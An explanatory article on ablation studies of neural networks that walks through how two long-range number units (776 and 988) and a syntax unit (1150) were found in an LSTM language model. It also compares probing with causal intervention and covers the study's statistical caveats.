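# Finding the units a neural network relies on by ablation: number and syntax units in LSTM language models

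## What does it mean to ablate a unit, and what does it measure?

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network to find out what the network used it for. Here the parts are hidden units, each of which is a single number that the network recomputes for every input. The experimenter replaces this number with a value that doesn't depend on the input, runs the network on a test, and compares its score with that of the intact network. If the score drops, the network was relying on that unit for that test. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated all 1,300 hidden units of a language model, one at a time, and found two that store whether a subject is singular or plural across the words between it and its verb.

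Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a piece of brain tissue and see which abilities are lost. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, cite experiments in which destroying the cochleas of newborn cats helped to show how early in life the brain combines the signals from the two ears. Silencing one neuron at a time in a living brain is technically difficult, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, but in an artificial network an experimenter can silence any unit exactly and record what every other unit does. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, were already scoring the units of small networks by what happened without them, partly to trim the networks and partly to understand them. In their 2019 paper, an early systematic study, Meyes and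 colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then removed units one at a time. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4.

### Units, layers and language models

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many small computations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any number a to a value between 0 and 1. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and nobody specifies what their values should be. Training compares only the final output with the expected one, and repeatedly adjusts all the weights to make the difference slightly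 smaller.

After training the weights stay put. What changes from input to input is each unit's activation, the value that comes out of its computation, and this is what ablation overrides. (Papers also say "neuron" for unit. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use that word for the output of a single dimension of any component of a network, so a layer with 768 outputs has 768 neurons.)

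A language model is a network that reads the beginning of a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) uses the example "the children went outside to play". Training raises the probability the model gives to "play" after the first five words, because that word came next in the text. No one tells the model which words are subjects or which are plural. Lakretz and colleagues studied a model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained this way on Wikipedia. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, converts each input word into 650 numbers, and passes these through two hidden layers of 650 units each.

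### How an LSTM unit holds on to a value

That model is an LSTM, short for long short-term memory, which is a kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, and the outputs of its hidden units at one word come back in as inputs at the next. Anything an early word contributes to a late prediction has to survive all the steps in between. In a plain recurrent network every step recomputes the whole state, so old information washes out easily. An LSTM unit has a memory value of its own, the cell state C, besides the output h that other units receive. Two equations govern them, with t counting the words:

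    C_t = f_t · C_(t−1) + i_t · C̃_t
    h_t = o_t · tanh(C_t)

The three gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t multiplies the old cell state: near 1 it keeps the old value, near 0 it wipes it. C̃_t is a candidate for the new content, a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the current word and on the layer's previous outputs, and the input gate i_t sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives at this word. (The function tanh just squeezes the cell state into the range from −1 to 1.)

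Suppose a unit stored 0.8 at the word "boys", and the sentence has now reached "car", with a candidate value of −0.9. If the forget gate is at 0.95 and the input gate at 0.05, the new cell state is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−0.9) = 0.715, so "car" has barely changed the stored value. If the two gate values were swapped, the cell state would be −0.815, and the value from "car" would have almost entirely replaced the one from "boys". In the first case, tanh(0.715) is about 0.61, so the unit outputs about 0.06 if the output gate is at 0.1 and about 0.61 if it is at 1. A unit can therefore hold a value for several words with little effect on its output, then release it when it is needed.

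Each gate has its own learned weights, and its value depends on the current word and on the previous outputs of the whole layer. One unit can therefore open and close another unit's gates.

### The number agreement task

Measuring what a unit contributes requires a test with a right answer. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used English subject-verb agreement, in which a third-person present-tense verb matches its subject in number. In "the boys near the car greet", the verb must be plural because its subject is "boys", even though "car" is closer. A noun in the position of "car" is called an attractor because it can cause a model to produce the wrong verb form, here "greets", when its number differs from the subject's.

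For a language model the scoring rule is a comparison of two probabilities. The model receives "the boys near the car", and the answer counts as correct if

    P(greet | the boys near the car) > P(greets | the boys near the car)

The model gets a sentence right if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one, even if other words are more probable than both. Accuracy is the share of test sentences it gets right, and random guessing would score 50%.

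A rule that always makes the verb agree with the most recent noun scores 0% on sentences with an opposite-number attractor. A damaged model that falls to about 50% on these sentences has presumably lost the subject's number, while one that falls well below 50% is making the verb agree with the attractor.

The choice of sentences matters just as much. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM directly on choosing a singular or plural verb, and it erred on only 0.83% of sentences from Wikipedia. But a version that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, erred on only 4.2%, so most real sentences are too easy to test grammar. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the full model's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and the nouns-only version was wrong 46.4% of the time. In the same study, a network trained purely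 as a language model did worse than chance on the harder cases. Linzen and Baroni recount that Gulordava and colleagues later got high agreement accuracy from an LSTM language model with no grammatical training, which made the inside of this particular network worth searching.

### Ablating one unit, and then all of them

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a value that does not come from the current input, while leaving all the weights and the way every other unit computes unchanged. Lakretz and colleagues used zero, but other values are possible and can change the result. Downstream activations still change because their input has changed, and this is how the ablation affects the output.

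To ablate a unit in an LSTM, the experimenter has to override its output, h_t, at every word. The unit's cell state keeps accumulating, but it can't affect the rest of the network while the output is blocked. If the experimenter blocked the output only at "car", the stored value would affect the network again at the next word.

The ablation effect of unit i on a task is a subtraction:

    effect(i) = performance of the intact network − performance with unit i ablated

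Mozer and Smolensky measured the same quantity using error, subtracting the error with the unit from the error without it because error rises as performance falls. *PruneShift* (2026), a framework for judging which units can be cut from a network, still starts from this difference, using loss as the error. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) divides the drop in score by the intact score to get a percentage decrease. This percentage can mislead when chance performance is high. If a network falls from 90% to 50% on number agreement, where chance is 50%, it has lost everything the task can detect, but its relative decrease is only 44%.

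The effect of removing a unit depends on both the unit and the task. When Meyes and colleagues removed the unit whose loss did the most damage in their digit network, accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each, while several other digits lost less than 10. An effect can also be negative, meaning that accuracy rises. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

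A single-unit sweep repeats the measurement for the whole network:

1. Choose a task and a fixed set of test sentences.
2. Run the intact network on them and record its performance.
3. Pick a unit and override its activation at every time step.
4. Run the same sentences again and subtract the new score from the intact one.
5. Restore the unit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other unit.
7. Rank the units by their ablation effects.

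Without step 5, damage would accumulate as the sweep went on, and it would no longer test single units. The sweep requires one full evaluation per unit, plus one for the intact network. With 1,300 units and the 600 sentences that Lakretz and colleagues generated for each condition of their tests, the ablations take 780,000 sentence runs per condition, which is manageable for a network of this size. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) counts almost 300,000 units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and each would need its own evaluation.

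Mozer and Smolensky found that measuring the effect of each removal directly took too much computation, even for their small networks, so they estimated it. They imagined multiplying each unit's output by a number, 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and calculated how steeply the error changes as that number starts to fall from 1. Backpropagation can compute this slope for all units together. But the slope at 1 predicts the error at 0 only if the curve between them is reasonably straight.

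Mozer and Smolensky give several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may not matter much to a network. The effects of the weights can cancel one another, the receiving units may already be near the limit of their range, or the unit may hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it. They trained a tiny network in which input A determined the answer completely and input B only correlated with it (at 0.6). Training gave B a sizeable weight, 1.23 against 3.15 for A, but when relevance was measured by removal, A's was 5.36 and B's was negligible. The example uses input units, but the same reasoning applies to hidden ones.

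### The other kind of ablation study

The "ablation study" section of a machine-learning paper often tests the design components of a system rather than silencing units. Researchers who have built a system from several components, such as a new training objective and a data filter, build and train it again without one of them to show that the component is useful. Allen Newell brought the word into artificial intelligence in this engineering sense, in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. A single paper can include both kinds of ablation. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masks small sets of neurons in language models and reports what breaks, and its "ablation study" section includes a check on the amount of noise used in its search method.

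This difference matters because a retrained system has had the chance to compensate for the missing part, while a network with an ablated unit has not. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters (sets of units that share weights) from a larger image network and then trained the damaged network again. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single episode of training, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer gone. A large ablation effect therefore describes the trained network as it stands, and does not imply that a network needs such a unit to learn the task.

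### Carrying information and relying on it

A unit can encode the subject's number without the network using that unit to choose the correct verb form, so encoding and use need to be tested in separate experiments.

Decoding, or probing, tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. The researcher records activations on many sentences, labels each sentence as having a singular or plural subject, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the subject's number. But the procedure doesn't involve the network's output, so it cannot establish that this information affects the output.

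A unit can encode number without affecting agreement. Suppose two units, A and B, both have activation +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. Unit A connects to the output score of "greet" with weight +2 and to that of "greets" with weight −2. Unit B connects to both scores with weight 0.5 and has no other connections. A classifier could decode number perfectly from either unit. But B always adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't change which verb form scores higher, and ablating it has zero effect on number agreement. If A is ablated, nothing in the network favours the correct form.

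(The gap runs the other way too. A unit with the same activation on every sentence carries no information about anything, yet later layers may have come to depend on that constant, and replacing it with zero can do damage.)

Real networks do seem to hold a good deal of information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular main subjects, so that number could not help with the task. They could still decode subject number from the networks' representations. For one LSTM-based network, the probe reached 78.9%, compared with 81.5% for a counterpart trained on ordinary data and a baseline of 50%. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, since probes for subject number reached only 67% to 70% when the vectors were randomly initialized.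 The experiment shows that the training task did not require the information, but only an intervention could settle whether the network used it anyway.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, intervened on a vision network that counts objects in an image. They replaced some of its activations with those from another image with a different count. In the final layers, probes could decode the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained objects, but swapping those patches' activations left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but swapping the patches' activations flipped the answer.

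The middle-layer result probably does not contradict *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), although it appears to. The paper argues that a network can only use a property that is extractable from its activations, though extractability does not guarantee use. Huang and Chang's linear probes had to identify the exact count from a single patch, and a rough trace of the count, too weak for that, could still be enough to change the answer.

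In a large language model, the two questions identify mostly different components. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features, each a pattern across many units. Only 2 of the 16 features that aligned best with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

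## Which units did ablation find in the LSTM language model?

Lakretz and colleagues ablated units first, then used decoding to explain what the ablations had left intact. Of the units they ablated, two had an exceptional effect, 776 and 988. Without unit 776, the network mostly fails to carry a plural subject's number past a singular noun, and without unit 988, it mostly fails to carry a singular subject's number past a plural noun. Ablating either unit does little damage when the verb comes soon after the subject, because a larger group of units also carries number over short distances.

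### The network and its test sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) built the network in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They took 90 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from English Wikipedia, trained 68 versions with different settings on 80 million of them, and used the other 10 million to compare the versions. The five best had an average perplexity of 52.1, which means that their predictions of the next word were about as uncertain as a choice among 52 equally likely words.

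Gulordava and colleagues also tested whether the model's ability to handle agreement depended on knowing which nouns usually go with which verbs. They replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing strings like "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 74.1%, so most of the ability did not depend on these pairings.

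For the sweep, Lakretz and colleagues wrote seven sentence templates and filled them at random from small pools of words, including 20 nouns, 15 verbs and 10 adverbs. They chose the words so that no combination would be absurd.

| Type | Example | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 0 |
| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | 1 |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | 2 |
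| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 3 |
| NamePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | 2 |
| NounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | 3 |
| NounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | 4 |

Every sentence has a version with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. In NounPP and NounPPAdv the second noun also varies in number, which gives four conditions each. A condition is congruent if the two nouns have the same number ("the boys near the cars") and incongruent if they differ ("the boys near the car"). A name like Pat is always singular, so NamePP has only two conditions. That makes 18 conditions of 600 sentences, or 10,800 sentences. Lakretz and colleagues left out relative clauses, as in "the boy that the girls like", because they contain a second subject and verb that have to agree.

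Only the incongruent conditions can expose a network that just copies the number of the nearest noun.

They also used real sentences. Linzen and colleagues had collected about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia, and Gulordava and colleagues had cut these down to a smaller set with many more attractors than ordinary text. They sampled 2,000 sentences with 0, 1 and 2 attractors, and kept every usable sentence with three (1,329) or four (347). This set is hard, but its single score combines results for singular and plural subjects and for many constructions.

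### Two units out of 1,300

The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms with the network intact and with each of the two units set to zero. A dash means a drop of less than 10%. Neither unit caused a drop of more than 10% in the conditions left out of the table.

| Sentences | Subject | Second noun | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | singular or plural | none | 100 | – | – |
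| CoAdv | singular | none | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| CoAdv | plural | none | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| NamePP | plural | singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| NounPP | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| NounPP | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| NounPP | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| NounPP | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| NounPPAdv | singular | plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| NounPPAdv | plural | singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
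| Corpus set | mixed | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Ablating unit 776 lowers accuracy by 44.0 percentage points on sentences like "the boys near the car greet", and ablating unit 988 lowers it by 33.0 points on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". Ablating any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance when the two nouns differed in number. Both units are in the second layer (units 651 to 1,300), whose outputs feed directly into the scores of the possible next words.

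A score of 48.0% means that other influences on the choice happened to favour the correct verb form in about half the sentences. These could include how common a particular verb form is, or a trace of the subject's number in other units. The choices weren't random, because the network is deterministic when tested.

Lakretz and colleagues call 776 and 988 long-range number units. The CoAdv rows show that distance can matter even without an attractor. "The boys openly and deliberately greet" has no second noun that could interfere, yet ablating unit 776 still lowers accuracy by 20.1 points. When the two adverbs have no "and" between them, ablating either unit has no noticeable effect. So whatever else carries number in the network is already unreliable after three words of this kind, though still right most of the time.

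### Why each unit matters for one number only

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) reports that each unit's activity stays around zero when the subject has the other number. Ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, so it changes almost nothing in those cases.

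Suppose the plural unit adds 2 to the score of "greet" after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. Ablating it then lowers the score of the correct form by 2 in every plural sentence and has no effect in the singular ones.

The labels "singular" and "plural" therefore depend partly on the choice of zero as the replacement value. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same network and sentences without ablation. They shifted the subject's word vector from a number-neutral midpoint towards its singular or plural form and calculated how much of the effect on the verb passed through each second-layer unit. The same two units had the most influence, for both singular and plural subjects. In every condition, each had more influence than a randomly chosen unit at least 97% of the time.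 Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be the network's neutral state for number. A silent plural unit may be part of how the network represents a singular subject, and zeroing can't reveal that.

The table has a second asymmetry, which the silent units don't explain. Losing unit 776 lowers accuracy even when both nouns are plural (from 99.0% to 78.3%), while losing unit 988 has little effect when both are singular. This is probably because the network defaults to the singular. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split each verb form's score in this network into the parts that came from particular words and the part that came from constants built into the gates. They then picked the verb form using only the constants' part of the score. On NounPP sentences, this gave the right form 98.8% of the time when the subject was singular and the attractor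 plural, but never when the subject was plural and the attractor singular.

If singular is what the network falls back on, the pattern in the NounPP rows makes sense. In "the boy near the car", nothing favours a plural verb, so the default produces the right answer without unit 988. In "the boy near the cars", the second noun does favour a plural verb, and unit 988 has to outweigh it. In "the boys near the cars", the second noun still gives some support to the plural after unit 776 is gone, but in about a fifth of sentences that isn't enough to overcome the default. (The CoAdv sentences with singular subjects fit less well, since they have no plural noun and still drop to 82.0% without unit 988. Perhaps "and" pushes the network towards the plural because it so often joins two nouns into a plural subject, but that is a guess.)

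Frequency does not explain the singular default, since Jumelet and colleagues found that the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common as the singular ones in the training text, partly because "greet" is also the infinitive. Lakretz and colleagues had proposed this frequency as the reason the intact network does better on plural subjects with a singular attractor (92.0%) than on singular subjects with a plural attractor (87.2%). The network seems to have both a plural and a singular bias, since the constants in the output layer are higher on average for plural verbs, while those in the gates favour the singular.

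### How the choice of sentences limits the result

Lakretz and colleagues needed constructed sentences, scored separately for each combination of singular and plural, to find both unit 776 and unit 988. If they had used only the Simple, Adv and 2Adv sentences, all 1,300 units would have looked individually dispensable for number. If they had used only the corpus set, they would have found unit 776, whose ablation lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but missed unit 988.

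Averaging over a mixed test set can hide a unit's effect. If removing a unit causes a 33-point drop on a quarter of the sentences, all of one kind, and no drop on the rest, the average drop is about 8 points, which would appear as a dash in the table. Unit 988's effect is especially easy to miss if the unit matters mainly where a plural noun intervenes and the singular default covers most other cases. A shortage of singular subjects is an unlikely explanation, because 68% of the subjects in Linzen and colleagues' full corpus are singular.

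Ablation can also miss units in easy sentences because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the lead. If "greets" leads "greet" by 5 and one unit supplies 3 of that, ablating the unit leaves a lead of 2 and the answer is still correct. This may be why Lu and colleagues disagree with Lakretz and colleagues about the Simple sentences. Lu and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 were the most influential there too, and object to calling them long-range units. Both findings can be true, since a unit can supply a large part of the lead without being necessary for the right answer. An ablation study could check this directly by recording changes in both the lead and accuracy.

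Ablating a unit that the network needs only for relative clauses, or only when six words separate subject and verb, would have no effect on any of these seven types of template sentence. The claim that two units stand out from the other 1,298 therefore applies only to these constructions and, for unit 776, to the corpus sentences.

### Units that follow the latest noun

The network still gets the Simple sentences right without either unit 776 or unit 988, so it can't be relying on those two units alone. To find out where else it stores number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, using only the activity of all the other units at the subject itself. They then applied the classifier, unchanged, to the activity of those units at each later word.

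They ran this test only on incongruent NounPP sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. In a congruent sentence such as one beginning "the boys near the cars", both nouns are plural, so a classifier that detected the number of "cars" would appear to have found the number of "boys".

They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen plural-subject sentence a higher "plural" score than a randomly chosen singular-subject one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was high at the subject, stayed fairly high up to the second "the", and fell to zero around the second noun.

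An AUC of zero means that the classifier ranked the sentences backwards. At "car" in "the boys near the car", the other units' activity looked just like their activity at a singular subject. They still represented number in the same way, but it was now the number of the latest noun. If they had stopped representing number, the classifier would have been guessing, and its AUC would have been about 0.5. When Lakretz and colleagues trained classifiers on unit 776 or unit 988 alone, performance stayed high throughout.

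Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had earlier run a decoding study on the same network, in *Under the Hood*. Using sentences with five words between subject and verb, they trained a separate classifier at each word position and tested it at all the others. Classifiers trained on those five words transferred well to one another, but the one trained at the subject transferred poorly. They concluded that the network holds number in a short-lived form around the subject and in a longer-lasting form afterwards. The ablations identified two units that the longer-lasting form depends on.

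Lakretz and colleagues then identified ten short-range number units in the second layer. Like units 776 and 988, they have outgoing weights that clearly separate singular from plural verb forms. When the network read the subject, its number could be decoded from any one of these ten units with an AUC above 0.9, and each unit reversed when a noun of the other number appeared.

Linzen and colleagues had seen a similar split between units in their own LSTM, which had only 50 units. They plotted activations word by word for "The houses of the man from the office across the street" and found one unit that stored the number of the main subject throughout and another that tracked the most recent noun. They did not ablate either unit.

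### Ablating the short-range units as a group

For the larger network, Lakretz and colleagues did test reliance. They set all ten short-range units to zero together, and in a separate run all twelve number units. Removing ten units could do some harm whichever ten they were, so a drop in accuracy would prove little by itself. For comparison they ablated 1,000 random sets of the same size. The number units did significantly more damage than the random sets on every one of the easier sentence types, with p < 0.01, which corresponds to fewer than 10 of the 1,000 random sets doing as much. (The single-unit sweep needed no random control of this kind, because it had already measured every other unit in the network.)

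This supports the claim that the network relies on the short-range units for easy sentences, but the comparison is fairly lenient. Lakretz and colleagues chose the ten units partly for their strong, opposite weights to singular and plural verbs, and most units in a random set will lack such weights. A stricter test would compare the ten with other units that have equally large weights to the verbs. Lakretz and colleagues also report the significance of the drop but not the accuracies, so it is unclear how much of the performance on easy sentences depends on these ten units.

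Something besides the ten units must also affect the choice of verb when unit 776 is ablated. At the end of "the boys near the car", all ten represent a singular noun. If they alone determined the verb, accuracy without unit 776 would be close to zero, but it is 48.0%. The output layer's bias towards plural verbs may explain some of the difference.

### Local and distributed coding side by side

Before the sweep, Lakretz and colleagues considered that number might be stored locally, in very few units, or distributed across many. A sweep works well for local storage, because removing one unit removes most of the stored information. When storage is distributed, the network can still work without any one unit, so every unit looks unimportant. This network uses both kinds of storage. To carry number across an intervening noun, it uses one unit for singular and one for plural, while over short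 distances it spreads number over at least ten units.

Each of the ten short-range units indicates the number of the latest noun very well by itself. Removing one does so little because the others carry much the same information. Calling this code "distributed" could therefore mislead, since the word can suggest information that exists only in the pattern across many units.

In the 2019 paper, Lakretz and colleagues call the two long-range units "grandmother cells", the neuroscientists' term for a cell that represents one specific thing. Lakretz, Dehaene and King are more careful in their 2020 paper about what this implies for brains, since one unit in such a model could correspond to more than a million neurons.

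Both kinds of storage affect the choice of verb, and they can conflict. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that units 776 and 988 almost always hold the right number even when the intact network picks the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units may be causing these errors. Lu and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment. At the second noun, they fixed the new content entering the cells at its average value, so that the noun's own number could hardly enter the memory, and left the rest of the processing alone. Accuracy rose from 74% to 94% for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and from 80% to 92% for plural subjects with a singular one. When both nouns were plural, it fell from 97% to 91%, because the second noun had been helping.

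## How was it established what these units do?

A drop in accuracy shows that the network relies on units 776 and 988, but not how they work. Lakretz and colleagues therefore recorded both units' gates and cell states word by word, examined the weights connecting them to the verbs, and searched for other units that might control their gates. They proposed a circuit that includes a third unit, 1150, which is active from the subject until its verb and whose connections push the gates of 776 and 988 towards preserving the cells' contents. There is strong evidence that 776 and 988 store grammatical number and pass it to the verb, but the evidence that unit 1150 controls them is limited to connection weights and matching activity. The 2019 paper does not test that link by intervening on it.

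### Following one number through a sentence

Lakretz and colleagues first worked out from the LSTM equations what a unit would have to do to retain the number of a singular subject across a plural noun. In "the boy near the cars greets", the candidate value at "boy" has to differ from what it would be at "boys". The input gate has to open at "boy" to let this value into the cell, and the forget gate has to drop to erase the old content. From "near" to "cars", the input gate has to stay shut and the forget gate near 1. The output gate has to be open at "cars", the last word the network reads before it predicts the verb.

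The values below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues observed in unit 988, the singular unit. The cell starts at 0.2, a value left over from earlier words.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.9 | −0.85 |
| near | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.7 | −1.08 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.3 | −1.06 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.9 | −1.02 |

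At "cars" the candidate is strongly positive, the opposite of what the cell holds, but only 2% of it gets in.

The recordings of both units, averaged over the sentences in each NounPP condition, closely matched the ideal. Unit 988's input gate opens for singular subjects and unit 776's opens for plural ones, so each unit stays near zero when the subject has the other number.

The unit departs from the ideal only at the word after the subject ("near" in the table), where the input gate has begun to close but is not yet shut. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the second noun determines the verb's number, so a gate that shut immediately after "boy" would block that information. The delay may also explain the size of the stored value. They report that the singular unit's cell state is below −1 just before the verb. A candidate value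 never reaches −1, so a single write to an empty cell can't produce that state, and the unit must be adding to its content at a second word.

None of this needs an intervention, because the LSTM equations imply that if the input gate is near zero at "cars", that word has hardly changed the cell. Using a different calculation, Lu and colleagues found that the strongest path from subject to verb runs through the second layer's cell state. The recordings don't show why the gates take these values at these words.

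### From the cell to the verb

The number units feed directly into the scores of the possible next words. Each unit adds its output, multiplied by the weight of the connection, to a word's score. The units store the number they track, singular or plural, as a negative value, so unit 988 favours singular verbs only if its weights to singular forms are negative and its weights to plural forms are positive.

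In the example, the cell state at "cars" is −1.02, so the unit's output is tanh(−1.02), or about −0.77, when the output gate is fully open. If the unit's weight to "greets" is −1 and its weight to "greet" is +1, it adds 0.77 to the score for "greets" and subtracts 0.77 from the score for "greet". The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so this difference of 1.54 multiplies the odds of "greets" against "greet" by e^1.54, or about 4.7.

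Lakretz and colleagues plotted the actual weights from each unit to all the verbs in their test sentences. For units 776 and 988, the weights to singular and plural forms fell into separate groups, with the signs that the negative coding requires. The weights from unit 1150 and from two arbitrarily chosen units, 651 and 1300, did not separate this way.

A large weight has no effect if the unit is inactive when the verb is due. A later study of Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), multiplied each weight by the unit's average activity one word before the verb, which better measures the unit's contribution. The recordings had already shown that the English units are active at that point.

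The ablations, recordings and weights could have given conflicting evidence. For instance, if unit 776's weights to "greet" and "greets" had been equal, its ablation effect would have had to come through other units, and calling it a plural unit would have been much harder to defend.

### Searching for units that track structure

The gates have to treat "boy" and "cars" differently, though both are nouns. Lakretz and colleagues hypothesised that other units carry information about the sentence's structure and control the gates. They used decoding to find these units.

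They measured structure by syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. The words in "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing" have depths 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 4. Depth rises to 6 at "teachers", which is in a phrase within the subject, and falls to 2 at "are", when the subject is complete.

Deep words tend to come late in a sentence, so a unit that only counted words would predict depth fairly well. To separate depth from position, Lakretz and colleagues generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, then sampled words evenly across all combinations of position (7th to 12th word) and depth (3 to 8). This gave them 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences.

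They then fitted a linear regression that predicts depth from the activations h of all 1,300 units:

    predicted depth = b + w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_1300·h_1300

The fitting procedure penalised large weights, because a regression with so many weights can otherwise fit noise. On held-out data, the predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.85). Depths were spread evenly from 3 to 8, so this corresponds to a typical error of about two-thirds of a level. Adding word frequency to the regression made almost no difference.

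So the network's activations contain a good deal of information about depth, though that does not establish that the network uses it.

### Why a large regression weight is weak evidence

Lakretz and colleagues used the name "syntax units" for a small set of units whose regression weights lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation was 0.0786, so the cutoff was roughly 0.24 on either side of the mean. This isn't very demanding, since three or four of the 1,300 weights would have passed it if they had followed a normal distribution.

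Such weights also don't reliably show where information is. Suppose unit A's activation is depth plus noise, and unit B's activation is only that same noise. The best prediction of depth is A − B, so B gets a weight of −1 even though it carries no information about depth. Brain-imaging researchers know this problem well. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* (2026), a study of brain recordings, deals with it by calculating how each feature covaries with the decoder's output. In the example, B does not covary with predicted depth, so this method would correctly give it zero.

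Small weights can mislead too. *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* (2016) warns that a brain location with a weight of zero may still represent the category in question. Because the regression penalises large weights, ten units that carry identical information about depth each get a tenth of the weight that one would get alone, and all ten may fall below the cutoff.

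Correlations between units make the weights hard to interpret, so Lakretz and colleagues checked the selected units by ablation. As with the short-range number units, they set the whole group to zero and compared the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size.

| Sentences | Subject | Second noun | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| NounPP | singular | plural | < 0.001 |
| NounPPAdv | singular | plural | 0.011 |
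| Corpus set | mixed | mixed | 0.024 |
| NounPPAdv | plural | singular | 0.034 |
| NounPP | plural | singular | 0.052 |

Lakretz and colleagues call the last result marginally significant because it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It hardly differs from the result above it, so the two don't show that the syntax units matter for one condition and not the other. A bigger concern is that running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will fall below the threshold by chance. The strictest common correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, which only the first row meets. Still, all five results point the same way, and it would be surprising if the group had no effect on agreement at all. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper reports p-values for these ablations but not accuracies.

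### Unit 1150

Lakretz and colleagues next looked at the activity of individual syntax units during a sentence. Most had no easily interpretable pattern. The exception was unit 1150, which also had one of the highest regression weights. Its cell activity rises from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly right after.

The most informative recordings come from sentences with a second verb inside the subject, such as "the boy that watches the car greets the guy". In such sentences, unit 1150 stays active until the main verb (here "greets"), even when two nouns and two verbs come between the subject's main noun and that verb. It therefore doesn't simply stay active until the next verb, which would make it drop at "watches". It doesn't count words either, because its activity drops at different positions in different constructions.

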